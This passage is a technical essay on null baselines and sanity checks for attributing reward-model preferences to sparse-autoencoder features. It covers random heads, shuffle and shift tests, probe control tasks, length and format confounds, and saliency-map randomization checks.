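| Feature | Activation, chosen | Activation, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shows its working | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An isotropic random head draws each feature's coefficient from the same normal distribution. If one feature's activation is k times another's, its contribution is the larger of the two in absolute size with probability

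(2/π) arctan k

which is 94% for k = 10. Chemistry therefore tops the raw ranking for the chosen response under about 94% of random heads, yet it contributes nothing to the margin.

Scoring the margin removes chemistry from the list but leaves a milder form of the problem. "Shows its working" differs ten times as much between the two responses as politeness does. It therefore outranks politeness under 94% of random heads, so its higher rank is only weak evidence about the real head.

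The solution is to compare each feature with its own distribution over random heads. Suppose that the real coefficients, measured in standard deviations over those heads, are 0.5 for "shows its working" and 4 for politeness. Their contributions to the margin are 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and 0.5 × 4 = 2, so "shows its working" accounts for more of the margin. But 62% of random heads would give "shows its working" a contribution of at least 2.5 in absolute size, while only about one in 16,000 would give politeness a contribution of at least 2.

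A feature's activation difference between chosen and rejected responses is the same under every head, so it cancels when the feature's attributions are compared across heads. For a single feature, a head null therefore tests only the coefficient w_r · d_i. Testing whether the activation difference could be due to chance requires shuffled data.

He et al. instead control for activation frequency by matching features. They select the eight features with the largest attributions on half of their items, remove them on the other half, and compare the effect with that of removing random features. The random features match the selected ones in firing rate, the length of their directions and the sign of their attribution.

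Even when each feature has its own null, that null has to be hard to beat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares removing a concept's direction with removing ten random directions, for 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the concept's direction always had a larger effect on the separation of the hidden states, with a median ratio of about 2,550. A ratio that large is unsurprising, because a random direction in a hidden state with thousands of coordinates captures only a tiny part of any separation.

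### When random heads and random directions differ

For a single cosine, randomizing the head is equivalent to randomizing the feature's direction. A cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so its standard deviation is 1/√d whichever vector is random, even if the feature comes from a learned dictionary.

The two nulls give different results when the statistic covers the whole dictionary, because random directions are independent while learned ones often include near-copies. In an extreme case, suppose 65,536 learned features are near-copies of 1,000 distinct directions in 4,096 dimensions, and the highest cosine between any of them and w_r is 0.06. About 98% of random dictionaries of the same size would contain a higher cosine with w_r. Only about 6% of random heads would have a higher cosine with any learned feature, because the near-copies reduce the number of separate chances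 for a high cosine to about 1,000.

Random heads are the right baseline for testing whether a particular reward head is unusually close to some feature in a given dictionary. Testing whether the learned dictionary contains better directions than an arbitrary one requires randomizing the dictionary's directions instead.

### Concept directions in *reward-lens*

A head null applies directly to the cosines Nadaf reports. For each of six concepts, the library averages the differences between the hidden states of paired positive and negative examples, then scales the result to length 1. The slope in the table is the change in reward per unit of this vector added to the hidden state.

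| Concept | Skywork: cosine with w_r | Skywork: slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine with w_r | ArmoRM: slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
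| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

These cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.016 over isotropic random heads. Skywork's are 16 to 22 standard deviations above zero. ArmoRM's are much smaller, but still three to five standard deviations from zero. An isotropic null is evidently easy to reject for vectors of this kind.

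It is much less clear that the vectors represent the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet on Skywork both vectors point towards higher reward. All six cosines lie within 0.05 of their average, 0.29. This suggests that the vectors share a component. Perhaps the positive examples for every concept were also longer or more carefully written.

The shared component must come from the example pairs. A concept vector is a difference between two averages, and *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that any constant offset cancels in such a difference, so the average that all hidden states have in common can't be the source. *Probing the Probes* (2025) documents a similar problem in concept vectors from trained classifiers, which often classify accurately while relying heavily on properties that merely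 accompany the concept. The common average does inflate cosines between activations. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), cluster centres in a small language model have an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which drops to 0.002 once the mean is subtracted.

Nadaf's other results fit this explanation. Vectors built in the same way for four dimensions of quality had pairwise cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 on Skywork. In direct tests on matched responses, Skywork penalised confident wording, extra length and sycophancy, although the vectors for confidence, verbosity and agreement all have positive cosines. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That may be true, but a shared component would account for all three mismatches. The direct tests used only two or three pairs per property, so they are weak evidence either way.

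The published cosines allow a rough check. If confidence and hedging are opposites with a shared component, subtracting one vector from the other removes that component. The cosine of the result with w_r is

(0.261 − 0.245) / √(2 − 2c)

where c is the cosine between the two concept vectors. For c = 0.5, this is 0.016, or one standard deviation from zero. For c = 0.9, it is 0.036, a little over two. Skywork's head may hardly distinguish confidence from hedging at all.

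A proper null must keep the shared component and remove the concept. To test the confidence vector, a researcher could pool the example pairs from the other five concepts, keep their positive and negative labels, and randomly draw as many pairs as were used to build the confidence vector. Computing the cosine with w_r for vectors built from many such draws gives a null distribution. If the confidence vector's cosine of 0.261 is typical of this distribution, its alignment with w_r is not specific to confidence.

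Shuffling the labels within pairs would not work, because it removes the shared component along with the concept. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses label-shuffled vectors and random directions as controls for steering a language model, and the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. The control is more convincing there because the steered text was rated for the trait itself, a check that a cosine with w_r does not include.

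The distinction matters for editing. Nadaf proposes subtracting the agreement component from w_r so that the model stops rewarding agreement. If the agreement and helpfulness vectors have a cosine of 0.5, this edit would also lower the head's cosine with helpfulness from 0.29 to 0.13.

### The straight dose-response lines

Nadaf added each vector to the hidden state in amounts from −2 to 2. On Skywork, the reward changed almost linearly with the amount added, which Nadaf takes as strong evidence that the model represents the concept as a linear direction.

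The layer is crucial here. By default, the library extracts the vectors at the final layer and adds them back at that same layer, where only a normalisation step and the linear head remain. Adding an amount α of a unit vector then changes the reward by roughly

α × cosine × constant

as long as α is small compared with the length of the hidden state. The constant is the length of w_r divided by the normalisation factor. A random vector would give a straight line too.

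The slopes match this formula's predictions. On Skywork, the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.82 and 2.95 for every concept, so the "causal slope" is essentially the cosine times a constant. The ratio varies more on ArmoRM, plausibly because w_r is only an approximation for that model.

A real test would add the vectors at an earlier layer, because the later layers could amplify, cancel or fail to respond to them. It would also need to compare the slopes with those of random vectors of the same length and of vectors built from mixed concept pairs.

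## Shuffled activations and preference labels

To test whether a feature's activation difference between chosen and rejected responses is due to chance, which random heads cannot do, a researcher shuffles the data but keeps the model, head and dictionary fixed. Each feature then fires as often and as strongly as before, but its activity is unrelated to people's choices or the model's rewards.

A shuffle is valid only if the items it rearranges are exchangeable, meaning that every arrangement would be equally likely if the claimed effect were absent. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes permutations, which require exchangeable errors, from sign flips, which require errors that are independent and symmetric around zero.

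| Shuffle | What moves | What must hold if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | The labels "chosen" and "rejected" within each pair | A difference of +x is as likely as −x, and the pairs are independent |
| Permutation | A feature's activation differences, across pairs | Any pair's difference could equally well have gone with any other pair's reward margin |
| Stratified permutation | The same differences, but only among pairs of similar length or topic | The same, within each group |
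| Shift | A feature's activations, along the tokens of a response | The activations or the scores behave the same way from start to end |

### Flipping labels within pairs

In the simplest null, a coin toss for each preference pair decides whether its labels are swapped, and a swap reverses the sign of the activation difference. Suppose a politeness feature has differences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in six pairs, for a mean of 0.5. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. Only two of them, no swaps and six swaps, give a mean with an absolute value of at least 0.5, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

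Six pairs can give a p-value no smaller than 2/64, or 0.03, and five pairs no smaller than 2/32, or 0.06. With so few pairs, a single negative difference raises the p-value substantially. If the difference of 0.3 were −0.3, the mean would be 0.4, six of the 64 outcomes would be at least as large in magnitude, and the p-value would be 0.09. With 1,000 pairs there are too many outcomes to list, so the researcher draws a few thousand at random.

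Each coin toss should apply to every feature in the dictionary, so that features that fire together still do so under the null. The pairs should also be held out from the reward model's training, because the model's head has already adapted to the labels of its training pairs, and swapping those labels afterwards does not undo that.

### Matching differences to margins

Sign flips test whether a feature is linked to human choices. To test whether it is linked to the model's own rewards, the researcher can correlate the feature's activation difference with the reward margin and then permute the differences across pairs.

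Shuffling activation differences across preference pairs cannot detect a feature with a constant effect. If a feature is exactly one unit more active on every chosen response and adds 0.5 to every margin, shuffling changes nothing. A better statistic multiplies each pair's activation difference by its margin and averages the products. The null randomly flips the sign of each activation difference and keeps the margins fixed. For the constant feature, the statistic equals the average margin on the real data and is close to zero under the null.

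Neither version shows that the feature itself affects the reward. Suppose a "thanks" feature has a coefficient of 2, and a "greeting" feature with a coefficient of 0 fires on exactly the same responses. The greeting feature will correlate with the margin just as strongly and pass the same shuffle tests, yet removing it from the final hidden state would not change any reward. The greeting feature scores zero if the statistic includes the coefficient, as the contribution does.

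### Repeated prompts

Duplicates break the assumption that pairs are independent. If six pairs are three pairs that each appear twice, only three labels can be flipped independently, so there are eight possible outcomes. The smallest valid p-value is then 2/8, or 0.25, but a test that treats the copies as separate pairs can give 0.03.

A less obvious version of the problem arises when a prompt has several responses. If an annotator ranks four responses, a dataset can turn the ranking into six pairs. Flipping these independently gives 64 outcomes, but four responses have only 24 possible rankings. The other 40 contain contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Real rankings also make the average activation difference vary more than independent flips do, with a standard deviation about 1.29 times as large. In a dataset built entirely from such rankings, about 13% of unrelated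 features would pass a test at the 5% level.

The remedy is to shuffle in blocks. *Multi-level block permutation* describes shuffling whole blocks and shuffling only within them. Each prompt is a block, and the researcher either reverses all its pairs together or draws a new ranking of its responses. Geneticists have the same problem when their samples include relatives, and *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* notes that permutations that ignore the dependence between individuals give invalid inferences.

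### Shifting activations along a response

One way to find which tokens raise the reward is to apply the reward head at every token and correlate this running score with a feature's activation. The early scores are rough because the head was trained to score only final tokens. A larger problem is that neighbouring tokens have similar activations and similar scores, so a 300-token response provides far fewer than 300 independent observations.

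Neuroscientists call the resulting false findings nonsense correlations. In a satirical 2021 demonstration, Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices (recounted in The Transmitter). In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), Harris simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behaviour over 200 trials. A standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

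Permuting single tokens would destroy the smoothness that causes the problem. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) instead slides one series along the other. For a response of 300 tokens, the researcher takes the middle 262 running scores and correlates them with 262 consecutive activations, first at the true alignment and then at every shift of up to 19 tokens in either direction, for 39 positions in total. The feature passes if the true alignment gives the highest correlation.

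The guaranteed p-value is 1/20, not the 1/39 one might expect. A position is a peak if its correlation is higher than any other within 19 steps on either side. Two peaks can't be within 19 steps of each other, since each would have to be higher than the other, so any 20 consecutive positions contain at most one peak. If the series is stationary, meaning it behaves the same way throughout, the true alignment is no more likely to be a peak than any other position, so its probability of being one is at most 1/20. In Harris's simulations, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis for 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs of series and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones.

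Only one of the two series has to be stationary, but in text perhaps neither is. Responses tend to open with greetings and end with summaries or offers of help, and the running score may also drift in a consistent way towards the end. A circular shift, which joins the end of the response back to its start, makes matters worse because it creates a jump that the real series does not have. In Harris's simulations, it produced many more false positives than the ordinary shift. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that circular shifts approximately control false positives, but only for stationary series whose dependence fades quickly and for a statistic that a few entries can't change much. A table or a block of code can fill half a response, so it is doubtful that dependence fades quickly here.

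A safer null for a reward model pairs the activations from one response with the running scores from another of similar length. This keeps the smoothness of both series and any drift common to all responses. Harris recommends the same method for neural recordings, with whole sessions in place of responses, and asks for at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. An auditor usually has thousands of responses, well above that minimum.

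Holding out some tokens for testing doesn't solve the problem. Harris used neural activity to predict unrelated behaviour on held-out blocks of consecutive trials, and it still appeared to improve the predictions in 54% of simulations for one kind of behaviour and 92% for another. Training and test data should therefore come from different responses, and preferably from different prompts.

### Random labels in probing

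Some attribution methods train a classifier on the hidden states, as *SparseRM* does, and a flexible classifier can succeed even if the labels mean nothing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known control for this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

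| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags. The results on random tags show that the large network could have reached most of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising words, so that score is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

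A control task keeps more structure than an ordinary shuffle because it gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag. This lets a probe memorise the tags, which is the rival explanation that Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure. If each occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could predict the tags of new text, and even the large network would look selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task for every word in the training data, so the task is rather trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that the model represents word identity clearly.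 Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy.

To build a control task for a reward model, a researcher could assign each opening word a random score and, in each pair, label the response with the higher-scoring opening word as chosen. The researcher would then retrain the head on these labels and repeat the attribution. If the top features had contributions as large as those found with the real labels, the size of a contribution would not be evidence of a human preference.

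### Features that pass because of a confound

Shuffling breaks the link between a feature and reward, whatever caused that link. If people choose longer responses, a feature that tracks length passes the test, because its link to reward is real and the shuffle removes it. *SAFER*'s score, which sums activations over sentences, is open to this error.

The fullest demonstration is *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. Its rewards come from a public pool of reinforcement-learning outputs on reasoning problems, not from a reward model trained on preferences. The researchers labeled a text good if its reward was at least 2.0 and bad if it was at most 0.5, and kept 1,000 of each. The good texts had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the bad ones. The researchers then trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's layer 22 activations for these texts.

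The silhouette scores given earlier come from this SAE. They were 0.005 for the full set of features and 0.79 for a low-dimensional map of the selected ones. Two of the selected features were interpretable, one as symbolic mathematics and the other as procedural language, and many studies would have tested no further.

This paper also measures how well simpler information separates the classes. The AUC below is the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for probes, so guessing gives 0.5.

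| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Counts of words and short phrases | 0.83 in cross-validation, 0.75 on held-out texts |
| The same counts without digits and answer cues | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

A boxed answer appears in 99% of the good texts and 69% of the bad ones. A feature that only detected boxed answers would have an AUC of (0.99 + 0.31)/2 = 0.65. It would also pass a label-shuffle test. With 1,000 texts per class, shuffling the labels produces differences with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the feature's 30-point difference would be 18 standard deviations above chance.

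The last control was a generic SAE, trained on ordinary text without the reward, and it failed to separate the classes. Even the 50 features that differed most between the classes gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The researchers conclude that the 0.79 comes from fitting the sample, and that the fitted signal is mostly whether the text contains a complete solution.

The evidence for fitting is good, but the evidence for completeness is weaker. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20. Removing the answer cues from the word counts hardly lowered their AUC, so the texts must also differ in other vocabulary. Some of those words may be associated with finished solutions, but the study can't separate them from words that reflect better reasoning. It also reports no AUC for the selected SAE features, so it is unclear whether they add anything to the word counts.

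The paper also acknowledges other limits. The evaluation sets are small, and all results come from single runs without error bars. The experiments did not include an SAE trained with the same recipe on unfiltered reasoning texts, so the generic SAE's failure could be due to its different training data rather than the missing reward filter.

### Length and format bias in current reward models

Confounds of this kind are also common in preference-trained models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded. All five models had a significant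 length bias. An older model based on DeBERTa chose between the unpadded answers at chance, but preferred the correct answer at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models penalised the padding, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data to remove a preference for length. A feature that tracks length can therefore contribute positively or negatively.

Shinoda and colleagues report accuracy separately for length and formatting. The first two columns show accuracy on RewardBench, split by whether the preferred response is longer. The last two show accuracy on RM-Bench, split by whether the preferred response has the more elaborate style.

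| Reward model | Preferred is longer | Preferred is shorter | Preferred is more elaborate | Preferred is plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 52.4 |

GRM and INF show almost no length bias, but their accuracy is close to chance when the better response has plainer formatting. An auditor who controlled only for length would miss this and could mistake a feature for bold text or lists for a feature for quality.

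The test data can contain such cues too. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text datasets, analysed the six parts of the benchmark RewardBench 2 without a reward model. In one part, length and formatting marked the rejected responses, and nine of the ten strongest cues were not words. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every response containing one had the same label. In the part on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant. The right controls therefore differ even between parts of the same benchmark.

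### Controlling for the confound

The most direct remedy is to shuffle only among pairs with similar values of the confound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The test is valid if, under the null, the feature and the outcome are unrelated among pairs with the same value of the confound.

In the earlier example, where people chose the longer response in 600 of 1,000 pairs, the researcher would shuffle the 600 wins and 400 losses among pairs with similar length gaps. Every shuffle keeps the preference for length, so a feature that is always more active on the longer response cannot pass.

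Now suppose the longer response is the politer one in only 500 of the pairs and wins 350 of those 500. If all the length gaps are similar, it would win about 300 under the shuffle, with a standard deviation of about 8. Politeness is therefore linked to people's choices in a way that length does not explain.

Wide groups leave some variation in length, while narrow ones may contain a single pair, which has nothing to swap with. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that doesn't need groups. It makes some permutations more likely than others, so that high activations of a length-related feature mostly go to other long responses. The researcher has to estimate how the feature depends on length, and errors in that estimate can raise the false-positive rate.

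Regression can handle several confounds at once. With one confound, the correlation between feature and margin after removing the effect of length is

(r_fm − r_fl · r_ml) / √((1 − r_fl²)(1 − r_ml²))

where f is the feature difference, m the margin and l the length difference. If the feature correlates 0.7 with length, the margin correlates 0.5 with length, and the feature correlates 0.35 with the margin, the result is zero. Over 1,000 pairs, an ordinary shuffle would have put that 0.35 about 11 standard deviations above chance.

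*Permutation inference for the general linear model* recommends the Freedman–Lane procedure, among other methods, for getting a p-value. The researcher predicts the margins from the confounds alone, permutes the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and refits the model with the feature included. Each null dataset then keeps the real effect of length and formatting.

The regression should include length, formatting and completeness together, because surface properties are correlated. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with a reward that penalized length. Its responses became shorter but more overconfident, and it answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. Similarly, if an attribution study controls only for length, a feature for confident wording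 could still look like an independent preference for quality.

A plain text baseline can account for more properties of the text than a regression that controls only for what the researcher thought to measure. The researcher predicts people's choices from surface measures and word counts, then adds the feature and checks whether predictions improve on new prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. Ordinary logistic regression on the hidden states also revealed this difference.

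However, the baseline must not be too strong. Every feature is computed from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text model could predict any feature and leave nothing for it to explain. The baseline should include only properties that count as rival explanations, which for most claims means length, layout, stock phrases and perhaps single words. Even then, some controls will remove part of a genuine preference. For example, thorough explanations need more words, so controlling for length will remove part of a preference for thoroughness.

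Rewriting responses avoids some of these choices. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the reward rises when the behaviour is added and falls when it is removed. For FsfairX, only 36% of the explanations that GPT-4o wrote passed, and the best explainer trained on this feedback reached 48%. These figures still lack a null baseline. If every rewrite moved the reward up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass, so the natural comparison is a set of equally large edits that add and remove something irrelevant.

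## What sanity checks on saliency maps showed about randomizing a model

Shuffling the data leaves the reward model intact. A researcher can also randomize the model itself, and most experience with doing so comes from work on saliency maps. A saliency map shows how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's decision, so it is an attribution to pixels instead of features.

### The two tests

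In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests, one that randomizes a model's weights and one that randomizes its training labels. In the weight test, they reset the layers to random values one after another, starting at the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. They also reset single layers and left the rest unchanged. In the label test, they permuted the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

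"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and ran both of its tests on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). It measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: the rank correlation of the signed scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG).

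| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the class score per unit of change in the pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | The map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | The signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated Gradients | A similar product, with the gradient averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one | The signs change, but the object's outline remains |
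| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Hardly any change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backprop | Hardly any change |

A saliency map that doesn't change with the network's weights depends only on the image and the architecture. Two networks that had learned opposite things would get the same map, so it can't show what either learned. In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, and both looked plausible.

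Training on permuted labels gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the insensitive methods to edge detectors, which need neither a model nor training data. They show how the resemblance can arise in a network with one convolutional layer, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine nearest units are active. In a uniform region the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

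### Signs, zeros and the chance level

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test depends on the similarity measure. An earlier workshop paper by most of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), concluded that random networks produce maps similar to those from trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis. They helped invent the method, but their argument is easy to check.

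Integrated Gradients always gives a score of zero to a pixel that is black in both the image and the blank starting image. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so the same 80% of pixels tie for last place in every map once the analysis takes absolute values. If a share p of the scores is non-zero, in the same places in both maps, and the maps are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is about

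3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

For p = 0.2 this is 0.98. The near-perfect correlation in the workshop paper therefore said almost nothing about the network.

When Sundararajan and Taly randomized the weights, the correlation fell to zero if they kept the signs of the scores, and levelled off at around 0.4 if they used absolute values on the non-zero pixels only. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random gradients gives maps with an average correlation of 0.42, because bright pixels get large scores in both, so the 0.4 isn't evidence of insensitivity either.

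*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports rank correlations with and without absolute values. It also calibrates the four measures by comparing real maps with pure noise, which gives similarities near zero. But pure noise is too weak a baseline for a method that multiplies by the input, because it removes the image's contribution to the map as well as that of the weights. The right chance level for Integrated Gradients on these pixels is 0.42.

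Feature attributions have the same form, f_i (w_r · d_i), with the activation in place of the pixel, and nearly all activations are zero. With 160 active features out of 65,536, the formula gives a correlation above 0.99999 between the absolute scores for one response under the real reward head and under any random head. An auditor who used this measure would conclude that the attribution does not depend on the head at all.

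In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then randomized it from the top down. The median cosine similarity between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after randomization was close to zero, whether or not the scores included multiplication by the input, so text attributions seem safer than image maps at first sight. Their explanation is that a word's score is a sum over hundreds of coordinates, in which positive and negative terms cancel. An SAE attribution keeps a separate score for every feature, so it probably behaves more like the image maps. Their advice to compare results with and without the multiplier therefore applies to SAE attributions too, which means comparing the contributions with the bare coefficients w_r · d_i.

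### When a random model gives the right answer

The choice of task can also make a good method fail the randomization check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may well respond to the digit too, and then the two maps agree for a reason unrelated to the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) treats the task as a confound because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests.

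One study used tasks designed so that a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out. In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. For a network with about 77% accuracy on this task, the maps highlighted only the espresso, while for a random network they highlighted both objects. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed the sanity check on these tasks.

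The evidence consists of example maps, even though Adebayo and colleagues strongly warn against judging maps by eye. Still, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to distinguish the existing methods.

Preference pairs can have the same defect as MNIST. If one response is a refusal and the other isn't, refusal features will differ between them whatever the head rewards, and those features may rank highest under many random heads. A researcher could build a better test by training a head on pairs where the chosen response always contains a certain phrase and length varies independently of the choice. Attribution should then rank the phrase's features first for the trained head but not for a random one.

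### Why noisy maps score well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the randomization test to rank methods. The paper compares it with an occlusion test, which replaces the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backprop did worse than the gradient methods under randomization but clearly better under occlusion.

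Part of the discrepancy comes from SSIM. One of its factors depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is zero for unrelated noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity, which the test counts as the best result. Adding noise to a method's maps can therefore improve its score. Gradients in deep networks already resemble noise, which gives them an advantage on this test.

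The rest comes from the lower layers, which top-down randomization leaves intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either. Large activations also tend to stay influential, as they did under random reward heads, and Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for neurons.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve still more. In such a network the output is roughly

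A(x, random weights) + B(x)

and randomization affects only A. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, because the model has hardly changed. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so resetting one block of a reward model may also leave much of the reward in place.

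Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test also has weaknesses. Blurring alters regions with many edges the most, so an edge detector might do well on it too. Their more modest conclusion, which doesn't depend on occlusion, is that the randomization test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but a larger change in the map doesn't make one method better than another.

### Revised tests

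Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One was to average the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods lost part of their advantage, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another.

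The other version avoids comparing maps altogether. It randomizes the whole network and computes

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

where entropy measures how evenly a map's scores spread over 100 bins. A faithful map should become less orderly when the network does, so its score should be positive. Pure noise is disorderly before and after, and should score about zero.

The entropy version of the test ranked Guided Backprop above the gradient methods, the reverse of the original result. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and random maps did not always come last. In a separate assessment of the tests' reliability, where 1 is perfect, the entropy version scored 0.55 to 0.74, a small improvement on the original's 0.52 to 0.69. The maps from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree under randomization, so all ten methods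 passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

### Three rules for reward models

The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. Recent results support three rules for applying it to reward models.

The similarity measure has to be chosen before anyone sees the results, because different measures can disagree about whether a map changed. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image classifier with built-in explanations, the built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, which alone would suggest that it failed the check. But the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative scores almost always have high cosines with one another. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), resetting the last three layers of an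 image network changed the maps from the paper's own method according to SSIM but not according to the other measures.

What the researcher compares matters just as much. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines both the routes along which an attribution method passes credit back through a network and the resulting maps. After full randomization of a vision transformer, the routes differed from the original ones about as much as those of unrelated random networks do, but the maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. An auditor reads the list of features, so the test should compare lists. For a reward model, a sensible measure is the correlation between signed shares of the margin, computed only over features active on at least one of the two responses. Comparing lists from pairs of random heads gives the chance level.

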